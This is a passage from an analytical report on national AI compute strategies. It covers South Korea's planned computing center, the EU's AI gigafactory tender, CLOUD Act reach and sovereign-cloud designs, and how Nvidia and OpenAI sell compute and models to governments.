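South Korea's science ministry wanted a national AI computing center worth more than ₩2 trillion (about $1.5 billion), owned by a joint company of the state and private investors. It invited bids twice in the first half of 2025 and received none. Companies disliked the original terms, which gave public bodies 51% of the shares, required the private partners to buy out that stake on request, and set a quota for Korean-designed chips. The ministry then cut the public share to under 30% and dropped the other two demands. In October 2025 a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, made the only bid, for a site in Haenam on the southwest coast. The consortium planned to have 15,000 advanced chips by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030.

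Without waiting for the center, the South Korean government used ₩1.46 trillion (about $1 billion) from a 2025 supplementary budget to order around 13,000 Nvidia chips and hire three domestic cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to install and run them. Part of this capacity is for universities, start-ups and model developers that the ministry selects.

At the end of October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea would receive over 260,000 chips. Most are for companies: Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai are to take up to 50,000 each and Naver 60,000. That leaves about 50,000 for government programs, including the 13,000 the government had already ordered. If each chip needed as much power as a GB300, the full allocation would require about 800 megawatts, so a lack of power or buildings could delay delivery as easily as a lack of chips.

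The ministry also holds a contest for domestic foundation models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, which receive computing time, data and help with hiring, and it eliminates the weaker ones through regular evaluations. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and the AI subsidiary of the game company NC. Naver's removal was a surprise because its model had scored well enough. But the model contained an image-processing component with weights from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry ruled that this broke the requirement to build independently. Critics could fairly call the rule burdensome, since developers everywhere reuse open components. South Korea is, however, the only one of the four countries to have enforced a definition of a domestic model against one of its own largest technology companies.

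### What control each design buys

States have the most control over how public machines are operated. DSIT writes AIRR's access policy and will do the same for the next machine, whoever hosts it. If a hospital network needed a thousand chips in an emergency, officials could reprioritize jobs at Bristol without negotiating with a cloud company. METI has similar power through AIST, but not over the chips at Sakura or SoftBank, where its subsidy secured domestic location and ownership. South Korea has partial control, because the ministry can allocate the chips it paid for but gave up a majority of the planned center to find a bidder. Canada's access fund gives the government a say in which companies receive help but little control over the machines they use.

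The British approach gives the government control of its compute, but only at a small scale. Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the world in November 2025, and Salmon found it in 15th place a year later, although it had lost no chips. A government that owns its machines has to pay for each new generation, while under Japan's approach, companies with their own customers pay half or more of the cost.

None of the four countries has much control over supply. Nvidia dominates the Japanese and Korean programs, and AIRR has split its orders among three American suppliers. Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, conceded to the Public Accounts Committee that the department would once have bought whichever chips performed best, probably from one or two American companies. It now wants a machine that accepts several kinds of chip, so that British designers can win a first large customer. DSIT has reserved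 £400 million of the £750 million budget for specialized hardware, starting with a £150 million commitment to buy new inference chips. South Korea tried to force the same result with a quota and got no bids. The British version is more likely to attract sellers because the state is the buyer and bears the risk that the new chips perform poorly. Even if the chips work, British designers will probably still need a foreign factory to make them.

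## Europe's gigafactories, data-residency law and sovereign clouds

The European Union already shares the cost of public supercomputers with its member states. It now wants private consortia to build seven much larger data centers and sell part of the computing time to public bodies. European governments are also arguing about which clouds their ministries may use, because American companies hold most of Europe's cloud data and a US court can order them to hand it over, even if it is stored in Frankfurt or Dublin.

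### AI factories and AI gigafactories

An AI factory is a publicly funded supercomputer with a team that helps people use it. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and member countries buy supercomputers together, oversees 19 of them. Start-ups and small companies get free support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, is equivalent to about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

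An AI gigafactory would be three to four times as powerful, and private investors would pay for most of it. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put the cost of each at €4–5 billion or more and describe two sizes:

| | AI factory | Medium gigafactory | Large gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Computing power, in H100s | up to about 24,000 | at least 25,000, later 75,000 | at least 40,000, later 100,000 |
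| EU money per site | part of the machine's cost | €100 million, later up to €400 million more | €200 million, later up to €800 million more |
| Other money | host countries | member states and private investors | member states and private investors |
| Main users | researchers, start-ups, small companies | paying customers, plus public users | paying customers, plus public users |

The H100 is only a unit of measurement here, and the EU expects bidders to install the newest chips. A medium site must eventually have 120 megawatts for its computing equipment, not counting cooling, unless the bidder can justify less. That could power about 53,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, so a site that used all its power would exceed the minimum computing capacity by more than half.

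### Where the €30 billion would come from

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026 that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Up to €10 billion of this would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), an EU page on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

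The legal basis is Regulation 2026/150, which the member states' governments adopted in January 2026 to add gigafactories to EuroHPC JU's tasks. The regulation allowed public authorities either to pay part of the construction cost or to commit to buying computing time, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique by the think tank Open Future. The tender uses the second option, so a consortium must raise the money and build the site. Public payments start only after the site passes a technical audit, and they run for five years. The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing hardware, and member states must at least match it.

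Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the rest depends on the long-term budget starting in 2028, which member states had not yet agreed on when the call opened. With the minimum national match, firm public funding comes to about €2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure.

For a medium site, that means €200 million, or €40 million a year, enough to rent 1,700 to 2,100 chips around the clock at $2.50 to $3 an hour, which India's IT minister gave as the global rate for an H100. That is 7 to 8% of the 25,000 chips the site must start with. For a large site, the share is 9 to 10%. The true share may be lower because public buyers want more than bare chips, and will spend about half the money on managed platforms for developing models and half on ready-to-use AI services, which suit ministries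 and small companies without AI engineers. If a public laboratory needs a large undivided block of chips to train a model, the operator only has to make its best effort to provide one.

### The bidders and the timetable

The European Commission's informal call for interest in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to its *AI Gigafactories* page. The call for firm bids opened on July 30, 2026, with a deadline of November 12. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) has since extended the deadline to December 3 for large sites and February 4, 2027, for medium ones, because some governments needed more time to get their share through national budgets. Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, but the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria have not.

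Winners get up to 18 months to open their first phase, so a site that signs its contract in spring 2027 could open as late as autumn 2028. They get another 12 months for the expansion once the EU has the money for it. Full-sized gigafactories are unlikely before 2029.

France has committed to ordering €100 million of computing capacity from a site in France, Agence Europe reported. That covers the national share of the first phase for a medium site, or half of that share for a large one. Lockwood, who tracks the prospective bidders, lists a Finnish, Estonian and Latvian consortium led by Nokia that would build in Kajaani, Finland, next to an existing EuroHPC supercomputer. The German cloud company Polarise (2026) announced in August that it intended to join a bid. The construction company Hochtief lost two important partners, Vodafone and the German hosting company Ionos, in the week of the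 December deadline, according to a Handelsblatt report (summarized in Seyfferth, 2026, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*).

Deutsche Telekom has not decided whether to invest. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reports that its chief executive, Tim Höttges, complained in November that the original plan had promised public use of 30 to 35% of a site, while the actual terms provide 10 to 15% at most. The higher range is close to the sum of two 17% shares, but those apply only to the cost of the computing hardware. Even 10 to 15% is generous for the first phase if H100s rent at the Indian minister's price. Höttges also said that operators must hold 60% of their capacity for public bodies, which would leave expensive machines idle. He said Telekom's investors could not finance this.

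### Size, customers and chips

The most obvious criticism is that the gigafactories are too small. All seven together would cost about $34 billion, roughly what Epoch AI expects the single Stargate campus in Texas to cost. The Commission replies that public money is supposed to attract private capital rather than pay for everything, and that the tender sets no upper limit on size. But a consortium that builds more than the minimum gets no extra public money, so it would need customers to justify the expense.

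Those customers may be hard to find. *Built for Purpose?* (2025), a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that only leading AI laboratories generate workloads as large as the gigafactories aim to attract, and that Europe has one such laboratory, Mistral. The study called a single anchor tenant highly improbable and recommended serving many smaller clients. Even Mistral may not need much extra space, because it already runs one of the EU's largest AI data centers at its Paris campus (McNeil, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026).

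Telekom's own AI data center in Munich is evidence that the many-client approach can work. It cost about €1 billion, opened in February 2026 and had sold out by November, with customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck. Telekom is doubling the number of chips there, but the expanded site will have only 20 megawatts, a sixth of what the EU wants at a medium gigafactory. A Telekom executive also said that finding customers was harder than finding money, land or power.

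The tender also allows American cloud companies to be anchor customers. They may control their own part of the site, and the services they sell from it are exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that this could strengthen the companies whose dominance the program is meant to reduce. EAIF (2026), an industry group, asked in March for capacity reserved for Europeans and prior approval for other customers. The EU adopted only part of this. A public governance body must approve access agreements with non-EU customers that raise security concerns, and the operator must screen all end users, including those of the American companies. An American company that passes these checks can still rent most of a site.

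The chips in Europe's gigafactories will still be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a Commission presentation (Ceccarelli, 2026), puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI hardware at nearly 100%. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supply. Bidders must plan to run European-controlled software within four years of a site's opening, but European chips are optional. The tender thus gives Europe control over each site's location, lead company and core operation, while the United States will keep supplying the hardware for the foreseeable future.

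### What the CLOUD Act can reach

EU companies held about 29% of the European cloud market in 2017, and their share has since fallen, according to European Commission figures in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The market researcher Synergy Research Group put the share at about 15% in 2025, compared with about 70% for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

In 2013 US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the warrant did not reach data abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. A cloud or communications provider under US jurisdiction must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

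Suppose a US prosecutor wants the chat logs of a German company that runs an AI model on an American cloud in Frankfurt. The prosecutor must persuade a US judge that the logs probably contain evidence of a crime. If the judge issues a warrant, the prosecutor serves it on the cloud company in the United States, and the company's engineers copy the logs from Frankfurt. No German court takes part, and the judge can temporarily forbid the cloud company from telling its customer.

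The cloud company can object, and the Act offers a special procedure for this if disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU opened talks on such an agreement in 2019. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order alone does not justify sending personal data abroad, so the company may have to break either American or European law.

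These warrants concern particular criminal investigations and don't give Washington general access to European data. Amazon has said that, since it began counting in 2020, no such request has led it to give the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. But in 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told French senators he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to US authorities without French consent. The risk is small for most companies, but the past record is less reassuring for a defense ministry, which has to consider what a hostile government could legally do.

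### What data residency protects against

Data residency, a requirement to store or process certain data inside a country, gives the local data-protection authority and police a site they can inspect. It also keeps data out of countries where the courts or security services could seize the servers, and reduces dependence on undersea cables.

Data residency does not protect data from a CLOUD Act warrant, because the Act depends on who controls the data. It also offers little protection if administrators abroad can log in, or if the provider stops serving the customer, as happened to British companies that used Anthropic's models in June 2026. Many residency rules cover only customer files, but a cloud also generates logs and technical data that can reveal who ran which model and when. The gigafactory tender closes this gap for a site's core operations by requiring that such data also stay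 in the EU.

### Four designs for a sovereign cloud

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to limit foreign legal or operational control over the customer's data. The four common designs protect against different things:

| Design | Foreign data order | Withdrawal of service | Loss of software updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company's European entity | weak | partial | partial |
| European operator with American software | strong, if the licensor has no access | good for months | weak |
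| European provider | strong, unless it has business abroad | strong | partial |
| Customer holds the encryption keys | strong for stored data | none | none |

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. A German company runs it separately from Amazon's other regions, with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says some of these staff have a copy of the source code, so they could maintain the service if it lost contact with the United States. This is useful protection against a cut cable or a short dispute. But Amazon still owns the German company, and a US court could find that this ownership gives Amazon control of the data. A sanctions order to Amazon would also force the German managers to choose whether to defy their owner.

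In France, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software on its own machines. France's cybersecurity agency approved it in December 2025 under SecNumCloud, a standard that caps non-European ownership at 24% for any one shareholder and 39% in total. A warrant served on Google would achieve little if Google can't access the data or the keys. S3NS inspects Google's updates before installing them, which makes a back door harder to plant. If Google stopped sending updates, the cloud would keep running, but it would get no new features or fixes for newly discovered security holes. A ministry could use the following months to move to another provider.

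Fully European providers, such as OVHcloud in France and Ionos in Germany, have no American owner and do not license their main cloud software from an American company. Much of that software is open source. Their foreign business can still expose them to foreign courts. In 2025 a court in Ontario ordered OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to disclose customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. European providers also offer fewer ready-made services than American ones. For AI, they mostly use the same Nvidia chips, whose drivers and built-in software come from Nvidia.

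Encryption with customer-held keys works with any provider. If a bank encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the keys in its own building, a cloud company served with a warrant can hand over only unreadable data. AI work is harder to protect because a chip normally has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it. Some newer chips decrypt data only inside a sealed area of the hardware, a technique called confidential computing, but the customer must trust the chipmaker's design. Keys don't help if the provider locks the customer out of the encrypted files, so a backup with another company is just as important.

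A government that mainly fears orders to hand over data could choose S3NS's design or hold its own encryption keys. One that fears a long break with Washington needs a European provider and a stock of spare chips. No design on the market fully protects AI computing against all three threats, because the chips' software still comes from the United States.

### The fight over certification

Since 2019 the EU's cybersecurity agency has been working on a common certificate for cloud services. France wanted the highest level to require a European headquarters and immunity from foreign law, as SecNumCloud does. The Netherlands, Ireland and several northern countries objected that this would shut out the best products and provoke Washington, and American cloud companies lobbied against it. A draft in March 2024 dropped the requirements, so the certificate covered technical security but barely addressed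 who could order the provider to hand over data.

In June 2026, the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). The law would promote data-center construction, aiming to triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reported that member states would have to assess the risks of the cloud services they buy for critical public functions, and that the results would guide their purchases.

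Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes CADA's four levels of assurance. Level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU, and level 2 requires proof of independence from non-EU countries. Level 3 adds criteria for EU ownership, control and staff. Level 4, which covers defense, requires the provider to show full control of its supply chain without foreign interference.

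An ordinary American-owned data center in Frankfurt could probably meet level 1, which requires little more than data residency. Amazon's sovereign cloud would struggle to meet level 3 because an American company owns it. Level 4 may be impossible for AI computing if "supply chain" includes the processors, since Europe has no domestic substitute. Governments would then have to grant exceptions for the systems they consider most sensitive, or run them on older and slower hardware.

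Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, criticizes the proposal for never defining sovereignty and reports objections from American cloud companies. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) adds that a preference for open-source software in public purchasing would hurt companies that sell proprietary software. Buyers have to apply the criteria for each level rather than the word itself, so the missing definition matters less than how strict those criteria will be after the European Parliament and national governments negotiate them. That is uncertain because the countries that opposed the French requirements in the certificate also vote on this law.

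### Localization elsewhere

Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. In 2021 it barred Mastercard and American Express from signing up new customers until they complied. India's 2023 general privacy law is looser and allows data to leave the country unless the government restricts the destination. Saudi Arabia's privacy law permits transfers abroad under certain conditions, but separate rules require sensitive government data to stay in the country.

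A 2022 Vietnamese decree required domestic companies, including foreign-owned subsidiaries, to store users' personal data in the country. Foreign companies without a subsidiary had to do so only if someone used their service to break the cybersecurity law and the company ignored the authorities' requests for help. The decree mainly helps the state reach data, whereas Europe's sovereign-cloud rules are meant to keep foreign states from reaching it. Storing data locally makes it easier for a country's own police to get, so residents of an authoritarian country may be safer with a provider abroad.

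### Data embassies

A data embassy gives a state legal control over machines in another country. Estonia, which wanted its public records to survive an invasion, signed the first such treaty with Luxembourg in 2017. Estonia's servers are in a Luxembourg government data center. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the protected space or seize the data without Estonia's consent, much as they may not enter a foreign embassy.

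Other countries have tried to turn the idea into a business. A 2018 law in Bahrain lets foreign customers' data in local data centers remain under their home country's law, if Bahrain has recognized that country for the purpose. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would go further and cover AI computing. It would let a foreign government run its own site in the kingdom under its own law, and let commercial data centers serve customers under the law of their home countries.

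A small state with little electricity could use a data center in another country, under a treaty with the host, to get large-scale computing without giving up legal control of its data. It would have to trust the host to honor the treaty and maintain the power supply. If it hires an American cloud company to run the site, the CLOUD Act still applies, because a treaty between two other countries does not bind a US court.

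## How Nvidia and OpenAI sell to governments

Most of the programs described so far run on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" in its pitch to the governments behind them. It sells machines, usually through a local company. OpenAI started its own sales program, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. It offers to rent part of a new data center and to supply ChatGPT to citizens and officials.

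### Nvidia's pitch to heads of state

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to produce its own AI, because its data contains its culture and history. In Mumbai that October, he compared exporting data and importing AI to exporting flour and importing bread. He has made this case in person to Narendra Modi, Emmanuel Macron and Keir Starmer.

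The comparison is a better argument for training a national model than for buying chips, because a country can train a model without owning the chips. Some Japanese teams in the GENIAC program, for example, trained theirs on Google's cloud.

Nvidia rarely owns the data center. It looks for a telecom or cloud company that already has land, power, fiber and government customers. That company buys the chips and bears the risk that nobody rents them. In June 2025 Nvidia announced partnerships of this kind with Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Swisscom and Fastweb. Deutsche Telekom's data center in Munich follows the same model.

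A telecom company with no AI experience can build from a reference design, which specifies the servers, network, cooling and software for a site of a given size. This saves a lot of time, but it also steers the buyer toward Nvidia's networking equipment, which makes it harder to add another company's chips to the same cluster later.

Nvidia's software makes it harder for customers to switch to another company's chips. Most AI engineers write in frameworks that run on several makes of chip, but the speed-critical parts underneath often use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Engineers have to rewrite and retest those parts before the work runs well on an AMD or Google chip. Switching is fairly easy for a ministry that only runs finished models, but harder for a laboratory that has tuned its training code for years. Nvidia also sells a software package at a list price of about $4,500 per GPU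 per year, so licensing 10,000 GPUs would cost about $45 million a year before any discount.

Nvidia sometimes invests in its customers or guarantees their business. In September 2025 it agreed to buy, until 2032, any computing capacity that the American cloud company CoreWeave could not sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. It also invested about £500 million in Nscale, a British cloud company involved in several of the projects below. Later that year, Nvidia disclosed in a filing that it had guaranteed a partner's building lease for up to $860 million. Such guarantees reassure lenders and shift some of the risk of idle chips back to Nvidia. Because Nvidia is helping to finance some of its buyers, its sales are also a poorer guide to real demand.

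### What counts as sovereign revenue

Nvidia's yearly figures for sovereign AI come from executives' remarks on earnings calls. Its fiscal years end in late January.

| Fiscal year | Sovereign AI revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | almost nothing | $60.9 billion | about 0% |
| 2025 | about $10 billion or less | $130.5 billion | at most 8% |
| 2026 | over $30 billion | $215.9 billion | about 14% |

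The 2025 figure follows from chief financial officer Colette Kress's statement that revenue more than tripled the next year. In August 2024 she had forecast "low double-digit billions" for fiscal 2025, so revenue was at or just below the bottom of that range, then grew faster than she had predicted for 2026. NVIDIA's total revenue has also kept growing, and the company reported $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers.

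Nvidia's sovereign AI category seems to include sales to private cloud companies outside the United States and China, whoever ends up using the chips. Kress said the main customers in fiscal 2026 were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Dutch government has no chip program nearly large enough to explain the country's place on that list, but the cloud company Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam and has sold much of its capacity to Microsoft and Meta.

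A locally owned compute provider can sell mainly to foreign companies, as Nscale does. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of its contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). If Nvidia counts Nscale's purchases as sovereign, most of that compute will serve these two American companies. Only about 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs under contract were active at the end of August.

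### Eleven days without Huang

*Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA announced on November 12, 2026, that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. According to the article, he had been under pressure over extramarital affairs, and the press coverage had raised national-security questions. It says Kress took over temporarily, Harvey Jones became the company's first board chair, and Jones ruled out Huang's return the following Wednesday.

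Five days later Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang. According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), the board had heard from senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no national-security risk. Peck (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that President Trump had urged the board to bring him back.

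While Huang was out, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) that Nvidia's Gulf deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive, but would lose momentum without their main promoter. At the time, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts, check more carefully who uses the chips, and announce fewer spectacular deals.

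Huang's return removes the main reason to expect Nvidia to lose momentum. Closer checks are still likely because members of Congress had already used the turmoil to push for stricter chip controls. Governments that buy from Nvidia have also learned that Washington, which licenses the company's exports, can influence who leads it.

In Berlin in October, the technology analyst Nick Patience asked Huang whether Nvidia would help with Europe's energy problems. Huang replied in part that a delayed site is no great problem, because the chips are standard and can go somewhere else. That is reassuring for Nvidia's shareholders, but it means that a government whose grid connection is a year late loses its place in the queue for chips.

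### What OpenAI for Countries offers

OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries program with the aim of ten projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). It offered to help partner countries build data centers, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and set up national start-up funds with both local money and its own. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, which OpenAI described as an investment in "continued US-led AI leadership".

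As in any data-center deal, the host country also has to provide land, electricity and permits. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* reported that OpenAI and the governments would share the funding, on terms that vary by country. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* concluded that the plan aimed at cooperation under American leadership rather than at European independence.

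OpenAI usually plans to be a tenant in the data centers. In Norway, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, Nscale and the investment company Aker expected to own the site equally, and OpenAI would be an initial "offtaker", a customer that commits to buying capacity. Under this arrangement, a host government doesn't own any of the building or the chips unless it pays for a share.

The launch page says local data centers will support the sovereignty of a country's data, but it sets no common rule on who may store or read that data. A local site can keep prompts and files inside the country, but it does not shield them from the US CLOUD Act.

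### Safety and "democratic AI"

OpenAI's security commitments mostly protect its own models. In its security statement for the program, OpenAI promises that nobody will access its models or internal systems without its direct approval, that it will assess the risks before sending each new model to a site, and that it will work with US export-control officials. It warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations. A country could therefore host a large data center and still not get the newest model. The statement also lists keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America as a guiding principle.

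OpenAI also offers governments open-weight models, which they can copy to their own machines and run without its permission. It released the models in August 2025 and said in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that it was including them in the program. They are less capable than the company's best closed models.

The launch page defines democratic AI by example: people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that people disagree widely about what the term means. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* adds a few firm rules on safety and human rights for every version of its models, including those it adapts for a government.

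These rules limit what a model will do, but they don't require a partner state to hold elections or let courts review surveillance. The first partner, through the Stargate UAE project, was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. OpenAI is also responsible for enforcing the rules, and would have to confront a customer or landlord to act on a breach.

### The projects so far

RTÉ reported that eleven countries had joined by January 2026, each on different terms. Several of the agreements don't involve a data center. The table covers the main projects outside the Gulf.

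| Country | Main partners | What they announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Nscale, Aker | 230 MW, 100,000 GPUs by end of 2026 | OpenAI signed no lease; Microsoft took the capacity in April 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Nscale, Nvidia | up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, possibly 31,000 later | OpenAI paused it in April 2026 |
| Germany | SAP, Microsoft | 4,000 GPUs for public-sector AI | announced September 2025 |
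| South Korea | Samsung, SK | two sites, 20 MW at first | preliminary agreements, October 2025 |
| Argentina | Sur Energy | up to 500 MW | letter of intent, October 2025 |
| Australia | NextDC | a campus in Sydney | memorandum, December 2025 |
| India | Tata | 100 MW, with an option to reach 1 GW | announced February 2026 |
| Estonia | government | ChatGPT in secondary schools | reported under way in January 2026 |
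| Chile | government | training for civil servants, help for start-ups | non-binding, November 2026 |

The Norwegian plan looked optimistic from the start, because 230 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs is only 2.3 kilowatts each, less than Nvidia allows even in its own design for Rubin chips. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to rent about half the site but never reached an agreement. Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion there, agreed to rent another 30,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported that Microsoft will start using them in 2027.

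Construction has continued, and by September a contractor had signed to build three buildings totaling 100 megawatts, due for completion in 2027, as Fenstad reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026). That article still named OpenAI as the customer, which conflicts with the earlier reports of Microsoft's lease. Norway is getting a data center because Nscale found a second tenant, and cheap hydropower probably made that easier.

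In Britain, by contrast, OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project on April 9, saying it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identified copyright law as the regulatory problem and said there was no date for a restart. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* had said only that the company would "explore offtake" of the chips. The first 8,000 alone would have outnumbered those in the public Isambard-AI machine.

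Electricity prices were already known to be high when OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025. Bloomberg linked the pause to cuts in the company's spending plans before it sells shares to the public, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties may also have played a part. The project rested on a memorandum of understanding with the government, so OpenAI could withdraw without penalty.

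Chile's agreement is more modest and easier to keep. It specifies no investment and leaves the details for later, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

### Gulf money in OpenAI

Abu Dhabi is an investor in OpenAI as well as a host. MGX, a state-backed investment company, bought shares in OpenAI in 2024 and is a partner in the American Stargate venture, which aims to invest up to $500 billion by 2029. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 on energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a new financing round of $20–30 billion.

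RTÉ put OpenAI's value at $500 billion in January. At that price or higher, the whole round would buy less than 6% of the company, too little to control it. But OpenAI needs very large sums for computing, and an investor that can provide billions more next year has influence beyond its voting rights. OpenAI may find it hard to enforce its human-rights rules against a government that is its landlord, customer and shareholder.

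### What the competitors offer

Microsoft, Google and Amazon mostly sell cloud services from data centers they own or lease. Google offers customers worried about foreign control a version of its cloud that runs without an internet connection. In December 2025, Amazon introduced "AI Factories", for which the customer supplies the building and power and Amazon installs and runs the chips. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend services in Europe. These companies have more money than OpenAI to finish what they announce, as events in Norway showed, but customers that build on their managed services also become dependent on them.

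AMD competes with Nvidia by offering open-source software and a second source of chips, which helps governments that want bargaining power, as in Cambridge. Anthropic has signed agreements with governments on using its models but has no comparable program for building data centers abroad. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada let customers run their models on the customers' own machines, so a government can change its chip supplier or landlord without losing the model.

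### Sellers as advisers

In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run OpenAI for Countries. Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, said governments needed help understanding how AI fits into their economic strategy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). A month later Osborne was pitching to officials at Davos. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* tells countries they use far less of AI's potential than they could.

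That may well be true, but OpenAI earns more if governments believe it, and Nvidia earns more if they decide they need their own chips. Neither company has much reason to tell a finance ministry that renting capacity abroad would be enough. Overbuying is a real risk, as India's idle chips show. Independent advice can also be wrong. The consultancy Technopolis, which doesn't sell chips, produced an implausible estimate of Britain's needs. A government would do better to measure how much computing its laboratories and ministries already use, and how long they wait for it, before it hears any sales pitches.

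The companies reply that local capacity gives more people access to AI. OpenAI's open-weight models support this claim, and so do data centers that serve nearby hospitals or universities at a lower price. A data center does not improve local access if a foreign tenant has booked all of its capacity.

They also argue that if American companies don't supply these countries, Chinese ones will. Maginative reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the present as a window before the world chooses between democratic and autocratic AI. Huang has long said that export limits help Huawei. This argument is aimed at Washington, which approves the exports. A buyer that wants to become less dependent has little reason to welcome it, because staying on American technology means still depending on American suppliers.

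## China's hardware offers, and compute in Africa and Latin America

The American sellers' warning about Chinese competition is more convincing for data centers, cloud services and open-weight models than for AI chips. Chinese companies have built data centers and cloud regions on several continents, and developers around the world use Chinese open-weight models, but Huawei has proposed far more AI chip exports than anyone has confirmed. Many governments in Africa and Latin America lack the electricity, credit or customers for a large AI data center, so the choice between American and Chinese chips is often secondary.

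### Data centers, loans and cloud regions

Since 2015 Beijing has used the name Digital Silk Road for the telecom and computing side of its Belt and Road Initiative, a program of infrastructure projects abroad. A typical project pairs a Chinese contractor with a loan from a Chinese state bank, so a government with poor credit can start building without a private investor. In Senegal, Huawei equipped a national data center near Dakar that opened in 2021, and President Macky Sall told ministries to move their data there from servers abroad. In 2019 Kenya agreed to a package of about $170 million, with Huawei as contractor, that included a data center in the planned city of Konza.

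These deliveries are real, but they provide ordinary computing. According to Liang (2026), in *怎么一窝蜂就来了这么多“超节点”？*, conventional air cooling can handle 10 to 15 kilowatts per rack, while one of the large Chinese AI systems known as supernodes can draw 400 kilowatts and cost hundreds of millions of yuan (100 million yuan is about $14 million). Converting a small data center to liquid cooling interrupts its service. Huawei sells an air-cooled supernode that fits standard racks, which should suit the data halls it has already equipped.

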